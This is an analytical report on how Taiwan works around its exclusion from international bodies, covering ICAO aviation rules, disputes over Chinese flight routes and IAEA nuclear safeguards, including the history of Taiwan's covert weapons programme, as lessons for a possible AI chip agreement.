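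Taiwan also had the memory of SARS, a well-prepared health service and borders that an island can close, so the low numbers do not show that exclusion was harmless. Later waves, in 2021 and especially 2022, killed thousands. But the low numbers do mean that early 2020 cannot be used as proof that exclusion harmed Taiwan. They fit better with the other half of the campaigners' argument, that other countries lose what Taiwan has to offer. Sometimes that was money, such as the US$1 million Taiwan offered towards the fight against Ebola. A year later, Taiwan News reported, the United States was complaining that WHO still had not found a way to accept it.

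## Civil aviation: following the rules without a seat

Taiwan's air traffic controllers handle well over a million flights a year in some of Asia's busiest airspace. They follow the rules of a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which does not admit Taiwan to its meetings. Foreign airlines depend on these controllers, so the practical case for giving Taiwan a seat is at least as strong in aviation as in health.

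Governments created ICAO through the Chicago Convention of 1944, and it now has 193 member states, which meet in an Assembly every three years. Between Assemblies, a smaller elected Council runs the organisation and adopts its standards. These cover whatever has to work the same way across borders, such as pilots' licences, runway markings and the format of a flight plan. Members write the standards into their own law, and ICAO audits how well each government supervises aviation. ICAO's *Minutes of the Plenary Meetings* (2026) records that the Council's president gave certificates to 14 states at the 2025 Assembly for their progress in fixing safety or security deficiencies.

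The world's airspace is divided into about 300 flight information regions. In each one, a single authority coordinates traffic, tells pilots about weather and hazards, and raises the alarm when an aircraft is in trouble. Running a region does not imply owning what lies beneath it. The Taipei region covers about 600,000 square kilometres, some 17 times Taiwan's land area, and much of it is over international waters. *The PRC's Modification of Civilian Flight Routes in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), a legal brief from the US military's Indo-Pacific Command, says that ICAO established the region in 1971. Beijing took over China's UN seat later that year, but Taiwan went on running the region because air traffic still had to be managed and Taiwan had the equipment and staff to do it.

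The Taipei Times reported that Taiwan's Civil Aviation Administration (CAA) handled more than 1.85 million flights in the region in 2019 and 1.64 million in 2024. The 2024 figure is about 4,500 a day. The CAA has described such totals as instances of air traffic control service, so they may not count separate journeys.

### A guest at the 2013 Assembly

In September 2013 the president of ICAO's Council, Roberto Kobeh González, invited the CAA's head, Jean Shen, to that year's Assembly as his guest. She led a delegation of nine, the first from Taiwan to attend since 1971. Their badges read "Guest" and "Chinese Taipei CAA".

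ICAO defines observers narrowly. Its rule, quoted by the Caribbean news site SKNVibes (2016), allows the Council or the Assembly to invite "non-Contracting States and international organizations". To attend as an observer, Taiwan would have had to come as a state outside the convention, which Beijing would not accept, or as an international organisation, which it is not. Shen told reporters that ICAO's members had not agreed on either option (Shan, 2013, *Taiwan invited to ICAO meet as guest*). Guest status, which she called "very creative", allowed Taiwan to attend without anyone having to decide its status.

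Taiwan's delegation attended on the basis of the president's letter, which covered only one Assembly, and not under the written rule that admits observers. A Taiwanese deputy foreign minister said the invitation was more or less the same as an observer's, and that may have been true inside the hall.

The letter also depended on Beijing. Kobeh told Taiwanese reporters that he had sent it "at the suggestion of the government of China", the Taipei Times reported. Taiwan's foreign minister then told legislators that the United States had wanted observer status for Taiwan, but China had objected and proposed guest status instead. A legislator from the opposition DPP concluded that Taiwan's invitations would now have to go through China. In China Daily's *Taiwan invited to attend civil aviation assembly* (2013), China's aviation authority called the arrangement a sign of goodwill, on the precondition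 that it did not suggest "two Chinas". The authority added that the mainland had "actively assisted" Taiwan in getting information from ICAO.

ICAO did not invite Taiwan to its next Assembly, in September 2016, four months after Tsai Ing-wen became president. Taiwanese officials went to Montreal anyway and planned to meet friendly governments there, according to Taiwan Today, a government publication. Because WHO sent invitations every year and ICAO's Assembly met only every three, Taiwan received eight invitations from WHO during the friendly period and one from ICAO.

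In a bipartisan letter, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) says cooperation declined under Fang Liu, a Chinese national who was ICAO's secretary-general from 2015 to 2021. USINDOPACOM says that during her tenure ICAO denied Taiwan safety-related information and blocked Twitter accounts that criticised her over Taiwan. Her influence may explain some of this. But the 2013 invitation came from the Council's president, a different office, and Taiwan was still absent in 2022 and 2025, after she had left.

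The House members sent their letter six days before the 2025 Assembly, and Taiwan's government had also publicly appealed for an invitation. But Taiwan was not at the meeting, which the Council's president, Salvatore Sciacchitano, opened by welcoming UN bodies, industry associations and non-governmental organisations.

### How Taiwan copies the rules

Taiwan follows ICAO's standards although it has no seat there, much as it adopts export-control lists that it had no part in drafting. ICAO sells its publications to anyone, so Taiwan can easily obtain adopted standards. According to USINDOPACOM, it relies on partner governments for news of changes in ICAO's policies.

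The next step is to give the standards legal force. Article 121 of Taiwan's Civil Aviation Act allows the CAA to propose standards and procedures from international conventions and their annexes to the transport ministry, which can put them into effect. Taiwan can do this without being a party to the convention or getting any foreign government's agreement.

Controllers also have to work with their neighbours, because an aircraft that leaves the Taipei region enters one run from Japan, the Philippines, Hong Kong or mainland China. Before it crosses, controllers tell the next centre which aircraft is coming, at what height and when. Taiwan arranges the details directly with the other centres or through professional bodies. In April 2012, for example, the international federation of controllers' associations held a meeting in Hong Kong with participants from Taiwan, Japan, the Philippines and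 South Korea. The Taiwanese participants presented one paper on unidentified aircraft in their region and another on their preparations for ICAO's new flight-plan format, which came into use worldwide that November.

Airlines give Taiwan another channel to ICAO. Their trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), attends ICAO meetings and accepts airlines as members whatever the status of their home government. In June 2026 it elected the president of Taiwan's EVA Airways to its board, according to Taipei Times' *EVA Air president elected 1st Taiwanese board member of IATA* (2026). He can learn early what the industry expects from ICAO, but he represents airlines, and the CAA still cannot speak for itself there.

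Foreign regulators do some of the outside checking that ICAO's audits do for its members. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether the authorities that supervise foreign airlines flying to the United States meet ICAO's standards, and it gives Taiwan its top rating. This part of the workaround matters most for AI chips, because if Taiwan copied an AI agreement into its law, other governments would also want somebody they trust to check that its fabs complied.

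Most of the delay occurs before ICAO adopts a standard. Experts draft a change, ICAO sends it to members for comment, and the Council votes on it. Members then normally have several months before the change applies. Taiwan can usually be ready by then, as it was preparing to be in 2012, but it has no right to see the draft or to object if the change does not suit its airspace. It also misses the discussions in which members explain why they want a rule, and those explanations can matter when the wording is unclear.

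According to the House letter, ICAO keeps Taiwan out of technical meetings and "secure platforms", which denies it critical safety information that is not public. The letter does not list what Taiwan has missed. Taiwan's own data can also fail to reach ICAO. In 2013 an ICAO consultant told reporters that Taiwan's aviation data should reach ICAO through China. Shen replied that Taiwan had never asked China to forward anything and that the CAA posted its data publicly on its website.

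Taiwan can copy international aviation rules because most of them are public and change slowly. If an AI agreement's test methods were secret, or its technical limits changed every few months, Taiwan would find it much harder to keep up from outside.

### Flight route M503

In January 2015 China announced a new air route, M503, down its side of the Taiwan Strait, with three feeder routes linking it to cities on the Chinese coast. M503 comes within 7.8 kilometres of the median line, an informal boundary that is also the edge of the Taipei region. Taipei objected, and the two sides negotiated a compromise that March. The Taipei Times reported that, by the Taiwanese government's count, China has since broken that compromise three times.

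| Date | What China did | With Taipei's agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Announced M503 and feeder routes W121, W122 and W123 | No |
| March 2015 | Moved M503 six nautical miles (11 km) west, allowed only southbound flights on it and kept the feeders closed | Yes |
| January 2018 | Opened M503 to northbound flights and the feeders to westbound flights | No |
| January–April 2024 | Cancelled the move west and opened W122 and W123 to eastbound flights, towards Taiwan | No |
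| July 2025 | Opened W121 to eastbound flights | No |

Taiwan objects partly because of the risk of collisions. Its flights to Kinmen and Matsu, islands it holds close to the Chinese coast, cross the M503 route, and a USINDOPACOM brief puts the W123 route only 1.1 nautical miles (2 km) from Kinmen. Taiwan also worries that when traffic runs close to the median line, its air force has less time to react and may find it harder to tell a straying airliner from a warplane. The brief is partly advocacy, since it includes suggested language for criticising China.

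China has a reasonable argument for the routes. AMTI, a project on Asian maritime disputes at the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the busiest route along China's eastern seaboard carried 1,200 flights a day when China proposed M503, and that traffic was growing by 10 per cent a year. M503 lies wholly inside the Shanghai flight information region, and the government that runs a region normally plans the routes within it. According to the trade publication ch-aviation, ICAO had certified all four routes. In 2024 a Chinese spokesperson said that Taiwan is part of China and that changes to the routes were therefore an internal matter that needed no consultation.

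The last claim is the weakest, because air traffic safety does not depend on who has sovereignty over Taiwan. ICAO's planning manual advises governments to change routes "only after they have been coordinated with all parties concerned". It does not limit those parties to member states, and an authority whose flights cross the route is clearly one of them.

Without a seat at ICAO, Taiwan certainly lost the chance to be heard. USINDOPACOM cites an ICAO regional meeting in Kuala Lumpur, held a week after China's announcement, that had M503 on its agenda. A member could have objected there. In 2018 Taiwan asked ICAO to mediate, but ICAO did not acknowledge the request. Taiwan instead refused permission for 176 extra flights from China over the Lunar New Year. AMTI describes the refusal as a diplomatic message that did not noticeably reduce travel.

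A seat would have been much less likely to move the route. ICAO's procedure for settling disputes is open only to parties to the Chicago Convention, not to guests or observers, and it is slow. Qatar went to the Council in 2017 after four neighbours closed their airspace to its aircraft, and the Council had still not ruled on the substance when the neighbours lifted the blockade in 2021. ICAO did, however, help to arrange alternative routes within weeks of the closure. The United States or Japan could file a case over M503 on their own behalf, but neither is known to have done so.

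Taiwan obtained its only concession through direct talks with Beijing while Ma Ying-jeou was president. The concession lasted almost three years, well into Tsai Ing-wen's term.

### Airspace closures since August 2022

Under ICAO's standards, armed forces planning activities dangerous to civil aircraft should coordinate with the authority that handles the traffic, early enough for it to warn pilots. On the night of 2 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taipei, China announced live-fire zones around the island. The exercises began at noon on 4 August, so the CAA had less than two days to clear the affected routes. It worked out detours with Japan and the Philippines. China fired ballistic missiles into the area, some of which flew over Taiwan. In December 2025, China again declared live-fire zones around the island, and airlines again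 had to cancel or reroute flights.

*Taiwan's Continued Exclusion from the United Nations Risks Lives*, by Hsu, Taiwan's representative in Australia, lists these closures among the reasons ICAO should admit the CAA to its meetings. The closures are good evidence that Taiwan's controllers have a hard job, but they give little reason to think a seat would make China stop. Japan was a full member of ICAO in August 2022, when, by its government's count, five of the missiles landed in its exclusive economic zone.

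A seat would help more with managing a closure. Sciacchitano told the 2025 Assembly that ICAO had set up new teams to coordinate emergency responses and had revised its manual on flying near conflict zones. Few aviation authorities need these more than Taiwan's, which can probably buy the manual but cannot count on a place in the discussions. Exclusion does less damage than it might because Japan and the Philippines must handle the same diverted aircraft, and so have their own reasons to work with Taipei.

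Pressure outside ICAO has worked at least once. In April 2023 China planned a three-day closure of airspace north of Taiwan for what it called aerospace activities. Taipei objected, and China cut the closure to 27 minutes.

### Permission to fly over other countries

In April 2026 President Lai Ching-te was due to fly to Eswatini, Taiwan's only diplomatic ally in Africa, but Seychelles, Mauritius and Madagascar withdrew permission for his aircraft to cross airspace they manage. The US State Department called this an abuse of the civil aviation system, according to Reuters' *US criticizes China's pressure on African countries to block Taiwan president's trip* (2026). China denied applying pressure but expressed "high appreciation" for the three countries' actions, DW reported.

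In October, Pakistan also barred ordinary Taiwanese passenger flights from its airspace. Its defence minister said that under its one-China policy "only mainland China is allowed", according to Orient Aviation's *Pakistan closes its airspace to airlines from Taiwan* (2026). Many flights between Taiwan and Europe went over Russia instead. Pakistan lifted the ban after four days. A Taiwanese deputy foreign minister suspected China was behind it but gave no evidence, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan suspects China behind brief Pakistan airspace ban* (2026).

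ICAO membership does not reliably protect airlines from such bans. India and Pakistan are both members, and in April 2025 each closed its airspace to the other's airlines. But a member can at least complain in its own name, while Taiwan needs another government to complain on its behalf. In November 2026, seven months after the cancelled trip, the United States asked ICAO to investigate Mauritius and Seychelles, according to Arab Times' *US takes China dispute over Taiwan flight restrictions to UN aviation body* (2026).

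### The argument from Taiwan's safety record

It is awkward for Taiwan's supporters to argue that exclusion from ICAO hampers aviation safety while also praising Taiwan's safety standards. Hsu calls the CAA's safety practices "world-class" but writes that it has had to work "in the dark". USINDOPACOM warns of "unforeseen safety risks" but accepts that Taiwan still meets ICAO's standards and is developing a new air traffic control system to stay compatible with ICAO's global plan until 2032. An opponent can fairly reply that Taiwan's workaround is working.

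The reply is fairly convincing. Hsu, the House letter and USINDOPACOM do not name any accident or near miss that a seat would have prevented. The harms they can document are lost information, lost influence and extra work. These are real, but smaller than the campaign's language about lives at risk suggests.

But major crashes are so rare that a few years without one prove little. Two crashes by the Taiwanese carrier TransAsia Airways, in July 2014 and February 2015, killed 91 people. Taiwan's investigators mainly blamed the pilots and the airline, but in the first case they also found that the CAA's supervision had failed to identify or correct serious safety problems at the company. ICAO audits its members for this kind of weakness, but it does not audit Taiwan. Nobody can say whether an audit would have caught the problem in time, since airlines from audited countries crash too.

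## Nuclear safeguards: inspection without recognition

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly check Taiwan's nuclear sites, sometimes without notice, although Taiwan has not been a member since 1971. The agency, which reports to the UN, applies safeguards, a system of declarations, accounting and inspections meant to show that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Other governments wanted access to Taiwan because they feared it would build a bomb, whereas in health and aviation Taiwan asks for access to an organisation and China resists.

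A uranium-fueled reactor turns some of its fuel into plutonium. The plutonium has little military use while it remains in the highly radioactive spent fuel. But a reprocessing plant can separate it out chemically, and a few kilograms are enough for a weapon. A government with both a reactor and a reprocessing plant is therefore close to having a bomb, even if it says it built both for electricity.

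### The agreements in order

On 18 July 1955 the United States and Taiwan signed a cooperation agreement. The United States would supply nuclear equipment and fuel, Taiwan would use them only for peaceful purposes, and American officials could check that it did. The IAEA was founded in 1957. Taiwan joined it that September, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, and the United States and Taiwan later arranged for the IAEA to take over the checks.

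| Date | Agreement | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 1955 | Cooperation agreement, with American inspection | United States, Taiwan |
| 21 September 1964 | First transfer of inspection duties (INFCIRC/72) | IAEA, United States, Taiwan |
| 13 October 1969 | Safeguards on the Taiwan Research Reactor take effect (INFCIRC/133) | IAEA, Taiwan |
| 6 December 1971 | Second transfer agreement (INFCIRC/158), replacing the first | IAEA, United States, Taiwan |
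| 4 April 1972 | New cooperation agreement, replacing that of 1955 | United States, Taiwan |

The IAEA publishes safeguards agreements in its INFCIRC ("information circular") series. The 1969 agreement, which the agency announced in *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969), covered a reactor that Canada had sold to Taiwan, so the United States did not have to sign it.

Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, incorrectly dates INFCIRC/158 to 1964 on its *IAEA* page. According to the agreement's text, published in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), representatives of the three parties signed it in Vienna on 6 December 1971, and under section 32 it replaced a separate agreement of 21 September 1964. The copy of this text on the regulator's own website also cites the 1964 agreement as a different document. The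 regulator probably confused the two because their titles are almost the same. The IAEA's catalogue lists the earlier one as *The Text of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement*.

The correct date matters because the UN expelled Taipei's delegates between the agreement's approval and its signature. The IAEA's Board of Governors, the smaller group of members that oversees the agency, approved the request on 23 February 1971, while Taiwan was still a member. Six weeks after the UN vote on 25 October, the agency's director general, Sigvard Eklund, signed the agreement with a government named in the text as "the Republic of China". JAEA dates Taiwan's departure from the IAEA to the same month. If the request had reached the Board a year later, the UN would no longer have accepted that government, and the Board might well have refused. Anyone seeking a similar agreement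 for fabs would have no approval from before the expulsion to rely on.

### What INFCIRC/158 requires

Taiwan's main promise, in section 2, is not to use any listed item "to further any military purpose". The United States makes the same promise about a separate, shorter list, mostly of plutonium and similar material that Taiwan sends to it.

The agency keeps both lists, called inventories. When an American shipment reaches Taiwan, the two governments jointly notify the agency, normally within two weeks. They state the material's composition, form and quantity, and who sent and received it. The agency then has 30 days to confirm that it has listed the item or explain why it cannot inspect the item.

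Safeguards on listed items extend to related material and buildings. They cover plutonium from a listed reactor as soon as the reactor produces it, even before anyone reports it. They also cover a building while it holds listed equipment or material, and nuclear material from any other source once Taiwan uses it in listed equipment. If Taiwan and the agency disagree about how much plutonium a reactor has made, the agency's figure applies until they resolve the disagreement. Taiwan may not move listed material into a new building until the agency has accepted that building, or send the material to a third country where no acceptable safeguards apply.

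But INFCIRC/158 would not cover a laboratory that Taiwan built by itself, with no American equipment and no listed material. Agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 cover all the nuclear material in a country, but Taiwan left the agency before concluding one.

The agency carries out the inspections, and Taiwan must give its inspectors the same legal privileges and immunities that a member would. Each party pays its own costs. Under section 6, the United States suspends its own right to inspect an item while that item is on Taiwan's list.

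If the Board finds a breach, section 23 requires it to call on the government to remedy it immediately. If the government does not do so within a reasonable time, the Board can use the penalties in the agency's statute, which include reporting the case to the UN Security Council, cutting off assistance and demanding the return of materials. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference, where all members meet, can also suspend a member's rights, but this penalty cannot affect a government that is not a member. The agency may also stop applying safeguards that it can no longer apply effectively.

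Under section 7, an item is automatically removed from the list if the Board decides that the agency cannot ensure its peaceful use. The United States then regains its suspended inspection rights, and the agency may share what it knows about the item to help the United States use them. American-supplied material would therefore still be subject to inspection if the agency failed, or if a political decision in Vienna ended its dealings with Taiwan.

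The United States also kept all its other rights under the cooperation agreement. Pacific Forum's *Taiwan's spent nuclear fuel* (2024) describes one that still matters, the right to decide whether Taiwan may alter spent fuel, for instance by reprocessing it.

In a dispute, Taiwan has the same standing as the other two parties. Each names an arbitrator, those three choose two more, and a majority of the five can make decisions that bind all parties. If a party does not name its arbitrator, any party can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. Any party can end the agreement on six months' notice, but safeguards on plutonium already produced would continue until the agency released it, so Taiwan could not end safeguards on a stockpile by withdrawing.

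### How the arrangement survived 1971 and 1979

The IAEA's Board decided that the agency's relations with Taiwan would be "non-governmental", according to a footnote in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). The agency continued to send inspectors and receive Taiwan's reports, but it no longer treated the authorities there as a government.

Officials at the time did not think this arrangement was secure. *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999), a collection of declassified American documents published by the National Security Archive, describes pressure on the agency after 1971 to end its remaining low-level contacts with Taiwan. In August 1973 an American atomic energy official, Abraham Friedman, cited this pressure when he warned Taiwanese officials against building a reprocessing plant. He said the plant would need constant inspection,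 so the agency could no longer keep a low profile in Taiwan and might have to leave altogether, which could endanger Taiwan's whole nuclear power programme.

China's absence from the IAEA helped Taiwan's inspection arrangement become established. According to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*, China joined the agency only on 1 January 1984 and has sat on its Board ever since. When China joined, the agency had already been inspecting Taiwan on a non-governmental footing for 12 years, so China would have had to ask it to end an existing practice. At the WHO, where Beijing took its seat in the 1970s, Taiwan had to request a new arrangement over China's objection.

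The second threat was the end of American recognition in 1979. INFCIRC/158 lasts only as long as the US–Taiwan cooperation agreement, unless the parties extend it, so both could have lapsed. Congress prevented this with the Taiwan Relations Act, which kept existing agreements in force. JAEA credits the act with preserving both American nuclear supplies to Taiwan and the monitoring that went with them. AIT and TECRO took over the two governments' roles. In the Department of Energy's *Office of International Regimes and Agreements; Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2006), the two offices jointly make a formal determination under the 1972 agreement, as the original signatories would have done. In 2014 the two offices replaced that agreement with a new one, in which Taiwan committed not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory.

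Other suppliers could use the arrangement too. In 1980 West German firms wanted to take part in Taiwanese reactor projects, and agency officials told Bonn that it could add any exports to the list under INFCIRC/158. American officials then drew up conditions under which Washington and Taipei would both have to approve each addition, and Taiwan's promises to the United States would have to cover the German items as well (Burr, 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*). West Germany, which had no diplomatic relations with Taipei, could therefore trade under international safeguards without signing anything with Taiwan, and Washington gained a say over its competitors' sales.

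The IAEA's publications place Taiwan in footnotes, under the name "Taiwan, China". *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, and a footnote to that number adds "And Taiwan, China." Another note disclaims any opinion on the legal status of any territory. The agency's online catalogue lists *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* under "China", although the document's title still includes "Republic of China". But China's factsheet lists only the safeguards agreements that Beijing signed. The agency can thus inspect Taiwan without listing it as a state or making Beijing answerable for Taiwan's reactors.

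### Treaties with three depositaries

The test-ban treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, was an early attempt to get rival governments into one treaty without settling who was a state. Its drafters named the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as depositaries, instead of just one country, so that a government could sign in whichever capital recognised it. The other two did not have to accept the signature, and no party had to treat another as a state just because both had joined.

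East Germany signed the test-ban treaty in Moscow, and West Germany, which claimed to be the only German state, signed it as well. Taiwan signed in Washington. The NPT had the same three depositaries. According to NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, Taiwan signed that treaty in 1968 and ratified it in January 1970. The United States kept accepting Taiwan's documents after the UN vote, which the UN Secretary-General could not have done. In 1973 it accepted Taiwan's ratification of the Biological Weapons Convention, which also has the same three depositaries.

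Governments disagree about Taiwan's status under the NPT. JAEA treats its membership as having ended in 1971, when Taiwan lost its UN seat. When China joined the treaty in 1992, it declared that Taiwan's signature and ratification in the name of China were illegal and void. The United States regards Taiwan as still bound. According to Burr, in December 1978, shortly before the United States ended its recognition of Taiwan, American officials prepared a confidential assurance for Taiwan to give that it considered itself bound by the NPT and the test-ban treaty. Taiwan has accepted these duties ever since, but it cannot attend NPT review conferences.

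The method works only if at least one depositary recognises the government that wants to join. In 1968 the United States still recognised Taipei, but none of the three depositaries does now. Taiwan therefore could not join an AI treaty with the same depositaries, just as it cannot join one deposited with the UN Secretary-General. To let it join, the drafters would have to name one of Taiwan's twelve diplomatic partners as a depositary, or write a clause allowing a depositary to accept documents from an entity that is not a state.

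### Taiwan's secret weapons work

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. Two years later, as Burr relates, a history professor with contacts in Taiwan's security services told the American embassy that President Chiang Kai-shek was personally pushing for a bomb. The military wanted to buy a reactor from the German company Siemens. That plan fell through, apparently because Chiang's science adviser, the physicist Wu Ta-you, convinced him that it would cost too much and lead to a confrontation with Washington.

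Taiwan then bought the research reactor from Canada. It went into operation in 1973 at the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research, which the military controlled. India used the same model to make the plutonium for its 1974 test. In November 1972, the CIA estimated that Taiwan's reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. Its analysts thought that Taiwan meant to develop the ability to build nuclear weapons, but doubted that it would test or stockpile them.

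Taiwan lacked a reprocessing plant, and in 1969 the Nixon administration refused to sell it one. In 1972 Taiwan negotiated with a West German firm, UHDE, for a plant that might have handled 50 tons of fuel a year. American diplomats objected in Bonn and Taipei. On 7 February 1973 they learned that UHDE had backed out under pressure from the West German foreign ministry, and the next day Taiwan's foreign minister announced that Taiwan would not buy the plant.

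In 1976 Rudolf Rometsch, who ran the agency's safeguards division, visited the research reactor and nearby laboratories, and his findings raised suspicions of secret reprocessing work. Meanwhile, American embassies were reporting that Taiwan was again talking to European suppliers. That September the United States demanded that Taiwan stop, and Taiwan promised to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing".

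Even after the promise, a team of American experts inspected the institute in January 1977. According to Burr, the American ambassador thought the team's report confirmed suspicions that Taiwan had decided to acquire the means to make a nuclear explosive. In March an official, probably an agency inspector, told a member of the team that safeguards did not cover an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond, through which someone could have removed spent fuel unseen. Inspectors had found no missing fuel, but they blamed the gap in safeguards on Taiwan's lack of cooperation.

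President Carter's administration then went much further, demanding that Taiwan shut down the reactor, hand over its plutonium, give up all work on enrichment and reprocessing, and place every present and future nuclear facility under the US–Taiwan cooperation agreement. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave in that April. His promise on the last demand closed the gap in INFCIRC/158 bilaterally, without a new treaty. The reactor later reopened on American conditions.

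In 1978 American inspectors found signs of a secret enrichment programme at a military institute. Chiang, by now president, was visibly angry at the new complaint. Burr recounts that Chiang told the ambassador hardly any other government would put up with such treatment. But within a week he gave a broader written assurance than before.

Work resumed in the 1980s. The fullest account is a 2018 book by researchers at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear proliferation. *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, the group's summary of the book, reports that in 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute to become able to produce weapons within three to six months of a decision. Taiwan planned to rely on computer simulation and trials with conventional explosives instead of testing a bomb, and to carry the weapon in a modified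 fuel tank under an aircraft. It also began to build a hidden and fairly large plutonium separation plant.

Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* reports that Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, one of the institute's senior engineers, was passing information to the CIA. He left for the United States in January 1988. American officials arrived in Taiwan soon afterwards and insisted that it permanently close the research reactor and make the separation plant unusable, which took 50 concrete trucks and most of the island's concrete production for a day. Taiwan also gave up its heavy water, which this kind of reactor needs, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan’s 20th century brush with a nuclear capability* (2019).

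Sources still disagree about how far Taiwan had got. Burr writes that it had not yet separated any plutonium at the facility the Americans found. But in 2004 unnamed diplomats told the Associated Press that samples taken by agency inspectors suggested that separation experiments had continued until about the mid-1980s. The Taipei Times reported that Taiwan's atomic energy council called this misleading and said that all such experiments had stopped in the late 1970s and had nothing to do with weapons. The sample results were preliminary, and they could also be consistent with Burr's account if Taiwan had separated tiny amounts in an older laboratory. The council's denial that the work had a military purpose is harder to believe, given the American record.

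### Inspectors or American pressure

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made some of the discoveries about Taiwan's nuclear program in the 1970s. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) calls the agency's part in them "vital". Taiwan volunteered little about its plutonium facilities, so the agency set out to inspect all its nuclear sites, installed more cameras at the research reactor and examined the spent fuel. These inspections went further than one would expect under safeguards based on a list of American-supplied items, and the United States drew directly on the results in its 1977 demands.

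Agency inspectors did less well in the 1980s. The main source of information then was Chang, and a large separation plant was under construction at a site the inspectors had been visiting for years. In their 2018 summary, the same researchers are more reserved about the agency. They write that it detected some suspicious work and missed some, and that it was struggling with a weak agreement in a territory it did not treat as a state.

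Each time Taiwan gave something up, American diplomats had first demanded it. Neither the inspectors nor the Board made Taiwan stop. The Board never formally found Taiwan in breach, so it never tried the penalties in section 23. Reporting Taiwan to the Security Council would also have put the case before Beijing, and Washington had good reason to avoid that.

The United States had unusual leverage over Taiwan because it supplied most of the enriched uranium for Taiwan's power reactors, sold it weapons and was its only serious protector. *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) argues that Taiwan's dependence for its security made repeated intervention possible. It adds that secrecy helped, because Chiang could yield without losing face in public, and that broad international opposition to the spread of reprocessing helped too. The suppliers also deserve some of the credit. West Germany's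 refusal in 1973 probably did as much to stop that purchase as anything the ambassador said in Taipei.

The effects of American pressure alone tended not to last. Washington extracted promises from Taiwan in 1973, 1976, 1977 and 1978, but had to intervene again in 1988. Each time it needed evidence before it could act, and in the 1970s some of the best evidence came from inspectors with a legal right to enter the facilities. It seems that inspectors made cheating harder and supplied part of the case against Taiwan, while American pressure ended the programme. Without a powerful ally pressing it to stop, Taiwan would probably have got further, even with inspectors present. The United States might have stopped the programme without the agency, since it had informants and could send its own teams, but it would have relied on secret evidence that it could not easily show to others.

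American officials saw that the two kinds of inspection could interfere with each other. When Chiang offered in October 1976 to host resident American scientists at Taiwan's expense, the ambassador hesitated, partly because their presence might suggest that Washington was dissatisfied with the agency's inspectors. He proposed visits by expert teams instead.

### Stronger rules, and what is left to inspect

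In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency responded with stronger measures, first as Programme 93+2 and then, from 1997, in a standard text called the Model Additional Protocol. Governments that accept it must declare much more, including research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make certain equipment. Inspectors can ask at short notice to see places outside the declared sites and can take environmental samples, which may reveal work done years before.

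Taiwan could not sign such a protocol as a state. Instead, its regulator and the agency exchanged letters in 1998, in which Taiwan agreed to carry out the same measures. The Nuclear Safety Commission correctly says that this was much earlier than most members. The IAEA list shows only five states with a protocol in force by the end of 1998. Japan followed in 1999, China in 2002, South Korea in 2004 and the United States in 2009. The list gives the dates of board approval, signature and entry into force for each state, but it mentions Taiwan only in the footnote, which confirms that the agency applies the measures there.

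The letters filled most of the gaps in the 1971 agreement, since inspectors were no longer limited to listed items. They have little legal basis. Taiwan could have refused, because section 31 of INFCIRC/158 provides for amendments to match the agency's new rules only if the governments ask for them. But it had strong reason to agree after repeatedly breaking its word for two decades.

Taiwan shut its last power reactor in May 2025, and the World Nuclear Industry Status Report (2025) treats its nuclear phase-out as complete. Inspectors now have less to watch, but their work continues because the spent fuel still contains plutonium. WISE International (2026) reported that spent fuel was still in cooling pools at the plants in April 2026. Taiwan had no final disposal site for the fuel, and politicians were debating whether to restart some reactors. Sending the fuel abroad would again raise the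 question of American consent.

The most recent count, for 2019, is that the IAEA was applying safeguards at 15 facilities in Taiwan (IAEA 2020). JAEA gave a figure of 19 in 2006, though the two may have counted differently. The IAEA includes facilities being decommissioned in its totals for states, so closing the power plants may not have reduced the number much. The regulator still reports routine and unannounced inspections.

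### China's attitude and Taiwan's lack of a say

China objects to Taiwan acting as a state in nuclear affairs, but it benefits from the inspections more than almost anyone. In 1976 the United States was pressing Taiwan not to build a bomb, and one of its main reasons was that it wanted better relations with China. Yet that October Chinese diplomats complained privately that the United States was helping Taiwan towards a bomb, as Burr found in a State Department memo. Institute for Science and International Security researchers write that the two governments even shared some information about Taiwan's nuclear activities, at meetings code-named "Opera Organizations".

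This is probably the main reason the arrangement has been so stable. Beijing could let Taiwan's observer seat at the World Health Assembly lapse and lose little. If it drove the agency's inspectors out of Taiwan, it would know less about nuclear work on an island it claims, and American inspectors could return under section 7. The name "Taiwan, China" and the label "non-governmental" also mean that Beijing doesn't have to object. The inspections continued under Chen Shui-bian, Tsai Ing-wen and Lai Ching-te, presidents Beijing refused to deal with.

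In return, Taiwan got mostly reactors, fuel and foreign suppliers willing to sell to it, but no place in the agency. Since 1995 Taiwan's regulator has posted a nuclear expert to the island's unofficial office in Vienna to deal with the agency, and the two sides exchange technical knowledge. But Taiwan has no vote in the General Conference and cannot sit on the Board that would judge any dispute over its compliance.

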